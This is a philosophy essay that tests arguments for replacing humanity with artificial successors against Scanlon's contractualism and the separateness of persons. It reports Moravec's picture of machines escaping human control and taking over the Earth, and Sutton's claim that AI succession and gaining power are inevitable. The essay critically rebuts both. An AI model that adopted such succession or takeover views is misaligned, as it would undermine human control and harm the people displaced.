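# Contractualism and the Replacement of Humanity: Could Living People Reasonably Reject It?

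## Scanlon's test for wrongness

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon first set out in a 1982 essay and developed in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Its central idea is that people should act in ways they can justify to each person their conduct affects. An act is wrong if even one person has a good enough objection to it, however much good it does for others. The theory is an obvious one to apply to proposals for replacing humanity, which would end or marginalise it in favour of other beings, perhaps future or digital ones, with better lives. Such proposals tend to rest on the size of the gain, but contractualism allows each person who would lose out to object on her own account.

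### The formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* reproduces Scanlon's 1998 formula, under which an act is wrong if it breaches any set of principles for regulating behaviour in general "that no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". Scanlon often states this the other way round, saying that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject.

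Scanlon's test applies to principles rather than single acts. *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon 2025) describes a principle as a general claim about what counts, for anyone in a given kind of situation, as reason enough to do a given thing. People have reason to care about these general permissions, and not just about single acts, because small effects add up. The harm one polluter does to you may be less than the loss of ten cents or a minute of life, but the combined harm from thousands of polluters is large. Similarly, helping a stranger once takes little effort, but having to help every time may take over your life. People also want strangers to stay out of their homes and want to be confident that they will, which requires general acceptance of principles against intrusion.

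"Informed" and "unforced" exclude agreement that someone gives because she doesn't know the facts or because another party has left her no real alternative. The test doesn't require an actual agreement. Scanlon now somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on a deal between the parties, whereas he bases morality on the reasons people have to accept or reject principles.

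The formula also depends on what people *could* reject, which may differ from what they do reject. Torture is wrong even if the victim never protests. In the 1998 book, Scanlon worried about self-sacrificing people who would agree to principles that are terrible for them; their agreement should not make it right to treat them terribly. So if some humans would gladly make way for better beings, their willingness does not show that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting it.

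"Reasonably" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A person can reasonably reject a principle when they have sufficient reason to, given a specified range of considerations, much as they can reasonably believe what the available evidence supports. The range includes other people's reasons, because the person rejecting a principle also wants principles that the others could not reject. So even if a principle burdens me, I should withdraw my objection if every alternative would put a heavier burden on somebody else.

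### The steps

In its simplest form the test runs as follows.

1. State the principle that would permit the act, and the alternatives to it. Often the main alternative is a principle forbidding the act.
2. List the standpoints, that is, the positions people would occupy under each principle: the person who acts, the one who pays, the one who gains, and anyone who must live knowing that others may act this way. Only those to whom a principle must be justified belong on the list. Philosophers say that they have *standing*, and they dispute who has it.
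3. Find the complaint at each standpoint. A complaint is one individual's reason for rejecting a principle, based on what the principle means for that individual.
4. Compare the complaints pairwise. Set the strongest complaint that any one person has against the principle beside the strongest that any one person has against the alternative.
5. See whether a complaint survives. If someone's complaint against the principle is stronger than every complaint against some alternative, that person can reasonably reject the principle. If the same goes for every principle that would permit the act, the act is wrong.

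In *What We Owe to Many*, Suikkanen (2004) simplifies Scanlon's test into a rule of thumb, under which we compare the most serious complaint any individual has against each option and choose the option where that complaint is smallest.

Scanlon always qualified the fourth step. Parfit notes in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* that Scanlon let numbers break ties between equal burdens and let them count when one burden is not much smaller than another. Scanlon now goes further and calls strict pairwise comparison a mistake, because someone deciding whether to reject a principle should consider everyone's opposing reasons, and pairwise comparison considers only the strongest. He still insists that the reason *for* rejecting a principle must belong to a single person.

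### Which complaints count

Nobody can interview everyone a principle would affect, so we base complaints on people's positions rather than their individual preferences. As Martin explains the method, we consider the *generic reasons* that people in a given situation plausibly have because of their position. For example, almost anyone has reason to want control over who reads her letters, which supports an objection to a principle that permits snooping. An exhibitionist might lack that reason, but her tastes don't weaken the objection.

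*Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) raises a worry about this generality, which is that generic reasons apply in only some of the cases a principle covers, so principles based on them seem too broad. For example, the ban on snooping also covers the exhibitionist's letters, even though the reason for the ban doesn't apply there. Scanlon's point about security partly answers this worry, because nobody could rely on the ban if each snooper could decide for himself whether his victim minded.

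People can also object to a principle for reasons other than being worse off under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. Someone burdened under the racist principle can object that it makes her race a reason to burden her, which fails to respect her as a person. She can't object merely to the size of the burden, since the random principle puts an equal one on somebody. A similar objection arises if a lawn survives as long as nine people in ten keep off it, and a principle lets a privileged racial minority walk there. Those who must keep off can object even if they would rather nobody walked on it and would gain no walks themselves.

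Two limits on complaints do much of the work in Scanlon's theory. Parfit named both of them, and wanted Scanlon to drop both.

Under the *individualist restriction*, a person rejecting a principle may appeal only to what it means for herself or another individual. We weigh complaints one person at a time, so a thousand people's mild headaches do not add up to one large complaint.

Under the *impersonalist restriction*, the goodness or badness of an outcome, apart from anyone's claims, is not a ground for rejecting a principle. Scanlon writes, in a passage Parfit quotes, that "impersonal values are not themselves grounds for reasonable rejection". *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) gives natural beauty and cultural goods as examples. Scanlon doesn't deny that impersonal values exist or that they give us reasons. He argues that grounds for rejection correspond to the concern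 we owe to individuals, which impersonal reasons by definition do not represent. If he is right, nobody can reject a principle protecting living people merely because the universe would contain more happiness without them.

### The Transmitter Room

Scanlon's best-known illustration (reproduced in Bertram 2006, *Philosophers and the World Cup*) is about a man called Jones. Electrical equipment has fallen on his arm in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. A World Cup match is on air, with an hour left and many people watching. Jones's injury won't get any worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon asks whether they should wait until the match is over.

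A utilitarian who simply adds up pleasures and pains will leave Jones in pain for the hour whenever the viewers' combined loss from a blank screen would be greater than the badness of his pain. However terrible the pain, the combined loss of a large enough audience would outweigh it. Suikkanen, who retells the case with billions of viewers, thinks it quite clear that the sum favours leaving Jones where he is.

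Jones's complaint against a principle that permits waiting is an hour of agony, and a viewer's complaint against one that requires immediate rescue is a missed quarter of an hour of football. *J* is far greater than *v*, so Jones can reasonably reject the principle that permits waiting, and waiting is wrong. *N* doesn't affect the result because no viewer suffers the combined disappointment of all the viewers, so nobody could put that disappointment to Jones as her own reason.

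Most people would free Jones, but it is less clear that the individualist restriction is their reason. One reader of Bertram's post observed that Jones faces a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit, which might explain the reaction by itself. Scanlon has also changed his account of the case, and now asks whether the viewers' enjoyment is relevant to the decision at all. The station may have led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, perhaps for money, but that assurance lapses when keeping it means leaving a man in agony. The station then has no obligations to the viewers to add up, and he thinks the passing enjoyment of strangers who were promised nothing gives it nothing to add up either. Audience size does matter when the station schedules routine maintenance, because maintenance doesn't cancel what the station owes its viewers.

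All of these accounts imply that we should free Jones. Their implications differ when the many have something serious at stake, and a defender of replacement will say that the beings she has in mind stand to gain much more than fifteen minutes of football.

### When the larger loss does not win

Jones's case might suggest that the person with more to lose in a given situation always has the stronger claim. Parfit read Scanlon this way and thought it raised a problem. Suppose Grey could give White one of his organs, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. White could then apparently reject any principle that lets Grey keep the organ, although most of us think Grey may keep it.

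Scanlon replies that Parfit has considered only the effects of one transfer. The principle White needs would let anyone demand an organ whenever he would benefit more from it than its owner would. Everyone under that principle is a possible donor as well as a possible recipient. White could keep the organ only until somebody turned up who would benefit still more, so he couldn't count on the extra years. That weakens his reason to reject Grey's permission to keep the organ, while everyone still has a strong reason to want secure possession of their own body. Scanlon concludes that White's reason is insufficient, though he grants that others may dispute this.

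He doesn't think the reply excuses people from easy rescues. Pulling a drowning stranger from a pond requires little sacrifice, and a duty to do it doesn't reduce the value of being rescued.

### Neighbouring theories, and the limits of this one

Contractualism differs from *contractarianism*, the view from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier that morality is what self-interested parties would agree to for mutual advantage. As Scanlon points out, on Gauthier's view other people's reasons bear on what you can justify to me only if I happen to care about those people or their likely actions affect me. John Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice for a society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, not knowing who they will be. Cohen (2015), in *The original position and Scanlon's contractualism*, notes that these people choose by rational advantage and make no use of the idea of reasonableness.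 Scanlon's parties know who they are, and they consider others because they want to be able to justify themselves to those others. Contractualism differs even more from utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total of well-being and which Rawls and Robert Nozick attacked for ignoring the separateness of persons. Well-being matters to contractualists too, but because a person could reasonably reject an argument that counted their well-being for nothing, as Scanlon says in a passage Darwall quotes in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*.

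In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) confines this test to "what we owe to each other", which is only part of morality. He lists some faults that fall outside it, such as not caring about developing one's talents. He also thinks cruelty to animals that cannot reason is open to moral objection, but on other grounds. So even if replacing humanity wronged nobody by this test, there might still be something badly wrong with doing it.

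### Is the test circular?

Critics have long suspected that the test is redundant. They argue that anyone can reject a principle on the ground that it permits wrong acts, but that we would then need to know which acts are wrong before applying the test, and so wouldn't need it. Ridge (2001), in *Saving Scanlon*, found the critics nearly unanimous that reasonable rejection is an unhelpful detour.

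Contractualists answer by keeping "it is wrong" out of the third step. Wrongness is the result of comparing everyone's complaints, so it can't also be one of them, and it doesn't happen to a person as pain or humiliation does. "It is unfair" is excluded too if it is meant as an overall verdict, so the victim of the racist principle has to point to what the principle does to her. Ridge adds that the objection might succeed if grounds for rejection had to be agent-neutral (the same for everyone), but that Scanlon's are agent-relative (reasons a person has because the life in question is hers). Scanlon also excludes appeals to rights. "People have a right to their organs" cannot show why Grey may keep his, because people's rights are among the things the theory is supposed to explain.

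Parfit raised a different objection, that if "wrong" simply means "disallowed by principles no one could reasonably reject", the formula is a "concealed tautology" that everyone can accept, whatever they believe about morality. He proposed that Scanlon make the more substantial claim that when such principles forbid an act, this *makes* it wrong in other senses, such as being blameworthy. In 2004 Scanlon conceded that he should not have presented contractualism as an account of the property of wrongness, and wrote that he could drop that claim without damaging the rest of his view.

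I think the strict charge of circularity fails, but it is still difficult to say when a reason is sufficient without relying on moral beliefs one already holds. Scanlon concedes that the question of which interests are relevant to a decision is broadly a moral one, and that judgements of sufficiency can be less clear than the conclusions they are meant to explain. In *Morality and Responsibility* he says he is still struggling with the problem. Even so, neither side of an argument about replacement can rely on ready-made verdicts. Someone who says that humans have a right to go on existing, or that better beings deserve their place, has stated a conclusion and still has to say what some individual would lose.

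## The case for replacing humanity and the forms replacement could take

Scanlon's test needs a definite principle, and "humanity should give way to something better" is too vague because it leaves open why better beings would have any claim to our place and what would happen to the people alive at the time. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, tries to answer both questions. He argues that we should let our species die out so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives than ours.

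### Shiller's argument

Shiller makes two assumptions without trying to prove them. The first is that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose. Such minds could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and have free will in whatever sense we have it. He only sketches an argument that they could be conscious. If artificial parts can do what neurons do, we could assemble them into creatures that act as we do, and it would be hard to deny that those creatures have experiences.

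The second assumption is that we could leave our defects out of our replacements. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made life go well. So we age and feel pain, we want things we can't have, and we are often cruel to one another. Shiller thinks a designer starting from scratch could avoid most of this fairly easily.

His moral premise comes from two principles about future generations. Under the *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*, we should not improve our own well-being when that would reduce the well-being of future generations by far more. Under the *Future Beneficence Principle*, we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. Both principles apply even if our choice affects who those future beings are. Shiller needs that clause because of the non-identity problem.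 People who suffer from a warmer climate may exist only because of the policies that warmed it, so those policies seem to have harmed none of them.

The rest of the argument goes roughly like this.

1. Human lives are a long way from being as good as lives can be.
2. We will be able to design artificial creatures whose lives come much closer.
3. Land, energy, materials and effort are finite, and they would produce more well-being if we spent them on such creatures than on more humans.
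4. Making the switch would cost living people comparatively little.
5. So, by the Future Beneficence Principle, we should make the switch.

Shiller calls the conclusion the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*. Once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer human extinction and devote the resources to them. (A creature that gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human can is what Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call a super-beneficiary.)

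He compares this with Julian Savulescu's principle of *procreative beneficence*, under which parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. If artificial offspring would live better than biological ones, Savulescu's principle already seems to favour them. Shiller prefers his own principle because it covers every later generation as well as the next one. If we could found a lasting utopia, its benefits to later generations would strengthen our reason to found it.

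Shiller considers improving humans instead of replacing them, but he doubts that we could repair an existing design as easily as we could start again, and even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. Some people value humanity for the diversity it adds to the world. Shiller replies that designers could produce more varied communities with the same resources, and that if a species is worth preserving for its own sake, a token number of humans would be enough. He extends the resource argument to other animals in a footnote, where he describes as "about as plausible" the stronger thesis that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth for the same purpose.

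### From not harming to benefiting

The moral argument depends mostly on the step from the first principle to the second. Few people think we may wreck the climate for our own economic gain, so something like the Future Nonmaleficence Principle is easy to accept. The Future Beneficence Principle is much more demanding, but Shiller argues that anyone who accepts the first should accept the second, because there is no good way to separate them.

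Shiller finds the distinction between doing and allowing suspect. One might use it to separate the two principles by saying that exploiting future people produces worse lives, while declining to help merely allows them. He thinks much of the distinction's appeal comes from the one between intending an effect and foreseeing it, which doesn't help here because neither principle mentions intentions.

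Alternatively, lowering people's well-being might be worse than failing to raise it. But our choices help decide which people will exist, so we can do little to lower the well-being of any particular person in the far future. A duty not to lower well-being would then have to be a duty not to choose the lower of two levels, which looks the same as a duty to choose the higher. Someone might answer that we must not make the future worse than it would be by default, though we needn't make it better. Shiller replies that there may be no default when the future depends so heavily on what we choose.

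He adds that almost every policy with large long-term effects will do some good and some harm. If only the harms counted, we would have to give up policies that are good overall.

This last argument shows only that benefits to future people must be able to offset harms to future people, which is less than he needs. Those benefits could do so without giving the living a reason to make sacrifices. You can hold that a railway's benefits to later travellers make up for its damage to later farmers, and still deny that anyone today has to make sacrifices to build it.

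The argument about identity is better, but it only covers people who don't exist yet. The two principles treat the living differently, because the first requires them to forgo a gain they could make at other people's expense, whereas the second requires them to accept a loss. I could agree that I mustn't enrich myself by ruining the future and still object to being made worse off to improve it. This difference may not matter much when the loss is tiny, but it matters more as the loss grows, so a lot depends on what "comparatively low cost" means.

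If the cost only has to be low compared with the total gain, then a lasting utopia makes almost any cost to the living, including their lives, low enough. The principle is far more modest and plausible if the cost has to be low in itself. Shiller seems to want something close to this modest version, since he says his principle supports extinction only if it can happen "in relative comfort". But the wording of the principle doesn't guarantee that, and his point about accruing advantages favors the comparative reading. A contractualist will also object that nobody ever enjoys the total gain.

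The climate example also differs from replacement in what happens to later generations. We condemn the polluters partly because we picture their descendants hungry or flooded out. If we decline to replace ourselves, later humans will live roughly as we do now. Shiller thinks such lives are well short of the best possible, but they needn't be bad. He lists three ways a sceptic might resist his argument: artificial minds may be impossible or undetectable, humans may have some value that nothing else could replace, or we may owe future generations very little. He calls the third view extreme. He doesn't list a milder one, that we owe later generations a decent world but don't owe that world the best possible inhabitants. Someone who holds this milder view can still condemn the polluters while rejecting the argument for replacement.

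### The limits Shiller sets

Shiller talks of engineering extinction, but he does not defend forcing the change on living people or propose that anyone commit suicide. Humanity could end because people have artificial offspring instead of biological ones, or because each generation is much smaller than the one before. He thinks the last humans needn't despair, since they would have one another and their artificial offspring for company.

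He also doesn't claim that anyone should be barred from having natural children, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave that decision to parents. He claims only that replacing ourselves is the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species. He takes no position on whether we are obligated to do it, so we may do nothing wrong by refusing.

Scanlon's test can't refute that last claim, because it is a test for wrongness and an act can be decent without being required. The test does apply to the means, and there Shiller's limits leave a problem. If people remain free to have children, humanity will end only if practically everyone declines. Suppose one couple in ten has children anyway. Their descendants will need land and energy, which by the third step of the argument artificial creatures could put to better use. Either the descendants keep these resources and the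 extinction never happens, or somebody takes the resources away, which is hard to reconcile with ruling out force. Shiller would tolerate a token human population for diversity's sake, but the families who refuse to die out may not agree to remain one.

### Successors as offspring

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed artificial successors long before Shiller did. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he foresaw a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Like Shiller, he had little hope for improved humans. In *After Life* (1989), he called a genetically engineered superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot", because its makers could build it only out of protein.

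But Moravec relied more on kinship than on better lives. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he argued that humans inherit information through both DNA and culture, and that culture already carries far more of it. Once robots were fully intelligent, he thought, the cultural part could exist on its own. These robots would have learned our skills and adopted our values, so we could regard them as the children of our minds. He told the writer Charles Platt, in *Superhumanism* (1995), that such robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

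The comparison is a poor fit for the future Moravec went on to describe. Children normally outlive their parents without killing them. Moravec expected machines in space to evolve out of human control and eventually want the Earth for their own purposes. He didn't think humanity would last long after that. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", but it would still be a killing.

Moravec also insisted that nobody would be forced. People would choose to buy a robot that cleans the house, then one that learns, then one that talks and seems to care about them. Each purchase may well be voluntary, but buying a cleaning robot isn't agreeing to a takeover, and people who never buy a robot would face it too. When Platt asked about those who don't want this kind of progress, Moravec said they would get used to it.

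Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) describes a "long, comfortable retirement" for the human race before any takeover. Robots do all the useful work, governments tax the robot companies, and everyone draws a pension, eventually from birth. People are much richer than we are but control very little. Robots can't vote, and Moravec thinks the vote will be one of the few advantages humans keep, which they will use mainly to protect their pensions. Meanwhile, the companies will understand human psychology well enough to steer their customers the way adults steer toddlers.

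The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which machines learn by trial and error), is a prominent recent advocate of replacement. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that "succession" to artificial intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity or could settle how the world should run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. Sutton thinks we should be proud of this succession, and in a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he presented AI as the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development.

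A forecast like this doesn't show that succession is permissible. If nobody could affect it, there would be nothing to permit or forbid. But people do decide what to build and how much control to hand over, and Sutton himself advises them on how to decide. He told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. I don't see how that fits with inevitability, since a change that arrives whatever people want is not voluntary for those who don't want it.

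Sutton also warns against feeling entitled to have things always go our way because we were here first. Shiller compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. These are fair warnings about some defences of humanity, but a contractualist complaint needn't rest on having been here first or on belonging to a favoured species.

### Successors as insurance

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça defend a much more cautious proposal, which they summarise in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024). They imagine that the Earth has become completely uninhabitable for carbon-based life. We might then leave behind silicon successors that inherit a human-like way of thinking. The successors are a fallback in case a catastrophe ends humanity anyway.

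Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that this accepts extinction too quickly and that the effort would be better spent on preventing it. If a hostile superintelligence caused the catastrophe, it might also stop the successors from getting started, and a friendly system strong enough to protect them could presumably have protected us. He grants that having no plan for the worst case might be irresponsible. But he doubts that creating successors would secure much of value if they were not conscious, a possibility Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow. He suggests that few of us would want extra years spent like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we wrote great books or played superb chess.

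Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that we can try to prevent extinction and prepare successors at the same time. They reject human imperfection as a reason to hasten extinction. They now have in mind successors that could become conscious, perhaps hybrids that include lab-grown brain tissue.

Erler's doubt about consciousness applies to Shiller too, who concedes that it is very reasonable to doubt we could ever know whether we had made a conscious mind. For contractualism, the fallback is mainly useful as a contrast with the other proposals. Nobody has to give way to the successors, because the catastrophe has already removed everyone. Living people might complain that the plan diverts money from prevention or adds danger, but not that they are being sacrificed for better beings. So the burden on the living in the other proposals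 comes from how humans disappear or are displaced, not from making successors.

### Five principles to test

Replacement can happen in at least five ways, and each calls for its own principle.

- *Killing.* Anyone may kill living people if this makes room for beings whose lives would be much better.
- *Withdrawal of resources.* Whoever controls the land, energy and materials that people live on may turn them over to beings who would get much more well-being from them, even if the people then die or fall into poverty.
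- *Imposed sterility.* Anyone may make people unable to have children, without their consent, so that beings with much better lives make up the next generation.
- *Voluntary non-reproduction.* People may choose to have no children, and may urge others to do the same, so that humanity dies out and beings with much better lives succeed it.
- *Gradual loss of share and influence.* People may keep creating more capable beings and handing work, wealth and decisions over to them, even if humans end up with a negligible share of resources and no real say in what happens.

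Shiller defends something like the fourth form. Sutton's succession and Moravec's long retirement are versions of the fifth. None of these writers argues for killing people or sterilising them, although Moravec is cheerful about a takeover that sounds like the first form. Both still need testing, because the Future Beneficence Principle would support killing and sterilisation if "comparatively low cost" meant low compared with the total gain.

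One form of replacement can turn into another. Withdrawing resources deprives people of what they need, whereas people who lose only share and influence may be better off than before in absolute terms. Moravec's pensioners, for example, own a tiny fraction of a vast economy and live in luxury. If they could no longer protect their pension by voting, their gradual loss of share and influence would turn into a withdrawal of resources.

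The line between voluntary and imposed childlessness is also hard to draw. A government could make families unaffordable for almost everyone without making anyone infertile, either by taxing children heavily or by letting artificial beings bid up the price of land. It makes sense to extend Scanlon's "unforced" condition to choices about children, so that a childless couple counts under the fourth principle only if raising a child was a real option for them.

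## Why the separateness of persons is raised against adding up benefits

Shiller's Future Beneficence Principle would support killing or sterilising living people if we could weigh their losses against the combined gains of everyone who came after them. In the 1970s, John Rawls, Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel objected to utilitarianism for adding up gains and losses in this way. They thought it ignored the *separateness of persons*, the idea that a gain to one person doesn't make up for a loss to another, though it may make up for a loss in that same person's life.

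### Ann's operation

Suppose Ann is unconscious after an accident and nobody can ask her what she wants. Her doctors can perform a procedure that will leave her in severe pain for two hours when she wakes, but will spare her ten hours of equally severe pain next month. Most of us think they may perform it. If Ann asks why she hurts, they can tell her about the ten hours of pain she will avoid.

Now suppose the procedure does nothing for Ann. The doctors take tissue from her, which causes the same two hours of pain, and use it to spare a stranger called Ben his ten hours. Anyone who just adds up pain will approve of both procedures, since each causes two hours of pain to prevent ten. But this time the doctors can justify Ann's pain to her only by pointing to the pain it spares Ben.

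Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, explains why someone might treat the two cases alike. Each of us may accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and it seems natural to let a society accept losses for some members for the sake of larger gains to others. Utilitarians have often imagined an impartial, perfectly sympathetic spectator who feels everyone's desires as his own and arranges them into one system. This spectator would see taking Ann's tissue for Ben as like going to the dentist. Rawls compares him to an entrepreneur deciding which product would make the most profit. Rawls objects that this conflates everyone into one person, and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

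Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, also starts from the dentist, along with diets and saving for old age, and asks why some people shouldn't bear costs for the overall social good in the same way. He answers that there is no social entity that undergoes the sacrifice for its own good. There are only individual people, and using one of them for the others "uses him and benefits the others. Nothing more." Nozick concludes that we may never sacrifice one person for another, which goes much further than Rawls. He also admits that separateness doesn't explain what is wrong with forcing people to do things for their own good, which needs a further argument. (That is why Ann is unconscious in both versions of the case.)

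*The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) quotes Nagel's alternative to adding up benefits. Nagel grants that no result can be completely acceptable to everyone when interests conflict. But we can look at each result from each person's point of view and choose the one that is "least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable". Suikkanen's rule of thumb for Scanlon's test is very similar.

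Nagel's rule seems to favour the doctors, though, because ten hours of pain are worse for Ben than two hours are for Ann. To protect Ann, a contractualist has to argue as Scanlon did about Grey's organ, by asking what it would be like for everyone to live under a principle that let doctors use unconscious patients for other people's benefit.

### Three claims that run together

The case of Ann and Ben has only one person on each side, so taking the tissue can't be wrong because the doctors added up benefits to many people. The phrase "separateness of persons" covers at least three claims, and someone could accept any of them without the others.

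- *No compensation across lives.* Ben's relief doesn't repay Ann for her pain.
- *No adding across lives.* This is the claim at issue with Jones and the football audience, and the individualist restriction applies it to complaints.
- *No treating people as containers.* A person is not a replaceable vessel for well-being. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer supplied the image when he described a view on which it doesn't matter if a receptacle gets broken, so long as its contents can go into another without spilling.

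The claim about compensation applies to killing, imposed sterility and the withdrawal of resources, because the people who lose out gain nothing from their successors' better lives. A defender of replacement might reply that some of them were compensated in advance. For example, a society might create one last human generation on the understanding that its members will die at fifty to make room. They would not have existed otherwise, and fifty good years are better than none. Nozick considers a similar case, in which a couple have an extra child whom they plan to kill at three, or at twenty-three. He replies that once a person exists, that person has claims even against people who created him in order to violate those claims. So the fact that the last generation owe their lives to the plan doesn't permit anyone to carry it out.

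Shiller's total is so large partly because it includes every later generation of successors. If we can't add benefits across lives, a defender of replacement has to find a single successor whose own gain is greater than a human's loss. That may be possible, since Nozick himself imagined a "utility monster" that gains enormously from other people's sacrifices. Contractualists have also found the claim that benefits can't be added across lives the hardest to defend. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that the part of his book on aggregation seemed to him the "least satisfactory".

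The claim about containers sounds most like an objection to replacement, and it applies well to Shiller's argument about resources. He compares humans with artificial creatures by how much well-being each would get from the same land and energy, as one might compare containers by how much they hold. But no one is killed under his proposal. The last humans live out their lives, and artificial creatures take the place of children who are never conceived. The objection is much stronger against killing a person and putting a happier one in her place.

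### Parfit on how separate people are

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit suggested that people may be less separate than the objection assumes. He defended a *reductionist* view of personal identity, on which a person's life over time consists of a body, a brain and a series of experiences linked by memory, intention and character. On this view, no further fact, such as a soul, makes next month's patient the same person as Ann. The links come in degrees, and many weaken over the decades.

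Parfit compares people to nations. A nation's existence consists in its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Once we see this, we may care less about the nation and more about its citizens. Similarly, if the unity of a life is less deep than we thought, it becomes more plausible to give less weight to whether a loss and a gain fall within one life, and more to how large they are. Rawls thought utilitarians fuse everyone into a single person. Parfit replied that they may instead be partly dissolving each person into experiences, which doesn't require treating everyone as one person.

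Parfit saw that reductionism might make us ask for compensation in more cases, including some within a single life. If a child has only weak links to the adult she will become, then burdening her for the adult's sake is a little like burdening one person for another. But he thought we might also give this demand less weight, and he claimed only that reductionism makes the utilitarian view more plausible.

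A contractualist can accept reductionism and still take Ann's side. Ann shares many memories and plans with the patient who would suffer next month, and almost none with Ben. This difference is one of degree, but it is very large. To have a complaint, Ann needs reasons to care how her life goes, and she can have those without a soul. If the links within her life are weaker than she supposed, her own future may compensate her less than she expected, but it doesn't follow that Ben's future compensates her at all.

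The same goes for a human who would lose her life to artificial successors. They won't remember her childhood or finish what she was planning to do next week, even if, as Moravec would say, they carry on her culture. Parfit's argument may be harder to answer for minds that can be copied, since it is less clear where one such life ends and another begins.

### Every theory asks for sacrifices

Other critics accept that people are separate but deny that this counts against utilitarianism in particular. David Brink points out, in a passage Chappell and Meissner cite, that Rawls's own theory often requires sacrifices from the wealthy without compensating them. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer make the same point about anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need. Chappell and Meissner add that utilitarians who ask us to make a sacrifice don't deny that the beneficiaries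 are different people, only that we could reasonably demand a veto over every trade-off that goes against us.

Alastair Norcross complains in *Two Dogmas of Deontology* (2008) that philosophers often raise the separateness of persons as an objection but rarely explain it in detail, much less argue for it. He thinks it combines at least two objections, one of which denies that the value of outcomes adds up across people. In *Aggregation and the separateness of persons*, Hirose (2013) considers various interpretations of separateness and finds that none gives us grounds to reject adding up benefits.

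Contractualists should concede a lot here, because their own theory permits burdens without compensation. Suikkanen cites what Parfit called the Greater Burden Principle, which lets us burden one person, who may get nothing in return, when nothing else would spare another a far heavier burden. If lack of compensation were enough to make a sacrifice wrong, we would have to agree with Nozick, whom most contractualists reject on this point.

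Critics of adding up benefits can still say that theories trade off interests in different ways. A hungry woman can tell a rich taxpayer that she can't eat without the tax, and he may see that her reason is more pressing than his reason for keeping the money. He can then withdraw his objection, whereas, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it would make no sense to talk of withdrawing a pain. This also answers R. M. Hare's argument that equal concern for everyone just means treating their interests as a prudent person treats his own, because a prudent person who goes to the dentist doesn't have to justify the visit to anyone who won't benefit from it.

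In *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, Brink (1993) argues that separateness is compatible with a utilitarianism that adds up interests while giving priority to the worse-off. In *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, Brink (2020) says that separateness raises questions about aggregation without resolving them, and he defends adding in some cases but not all. He seems right that the bare fact of separateness doesn't resolve these questions. Scanlon needs his account of justification to each person to get from this fact to the individualist restriction.

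Refusing to add up benefits can also seem to make everyone worse off, as an example of Parfit's shows. Suppose we think it better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of others an extra minute each. A year has 525,600 minutes. In a community of 1,051,201 people, we face this choice once for each person. If we always choose the year, everyone gains a year. If we always choose the minutes, each person gains one minute from every choice except her own, for a total of two years.

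Contractualists can agree that we should give the minutes, because Scanlon's test applies to principles that people live under over time. Each member of the community can compare two years for herself with one, and nobody has to add her minutes to anyone else's. The example can't support killing people to make room for successors, though, since the people killed would receive none of the later benefits.

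### Valuing each person separately

Richard Yetter Chappell gives the most careful reply to the container objection. In the comments on his blog post *Desiring Each Good* (2010), he and a reader distinguished two charges that the word "receptacle" can cover. One is that utilitarians value experiences rather than the people who have them. The other is that utilitarians treat people as *fungible*, or interchangeable, like banknotes.

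In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell answers the first charge by saying that happiness is good because it is good for the person who has it, so a utilitarian can relieve Bob's agony for Bob's sake. The second charge is harder to answer. Chappell imagines Connie, who has two poison victims in front of her and enough antidote for one. Saving either would produce the same total, so she feels completely indifferent, as if choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that her indifference is a deep moral mistake.

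He thinks Connie goes wrong because she values only one thing, total well-being, and sees each victim as a means to it. He calls her view *token-monistic* utilitarianism. On the *token-pluralistic* version he prefers, each person's welfare is a separate good, so Connie should want to save both victims and feel torn between them. If she imposes a small harm on one person to benefit another greatly, she should regret it for the first person's sake, whereas someone who spends five dollars to earn ten has nothing to regret.

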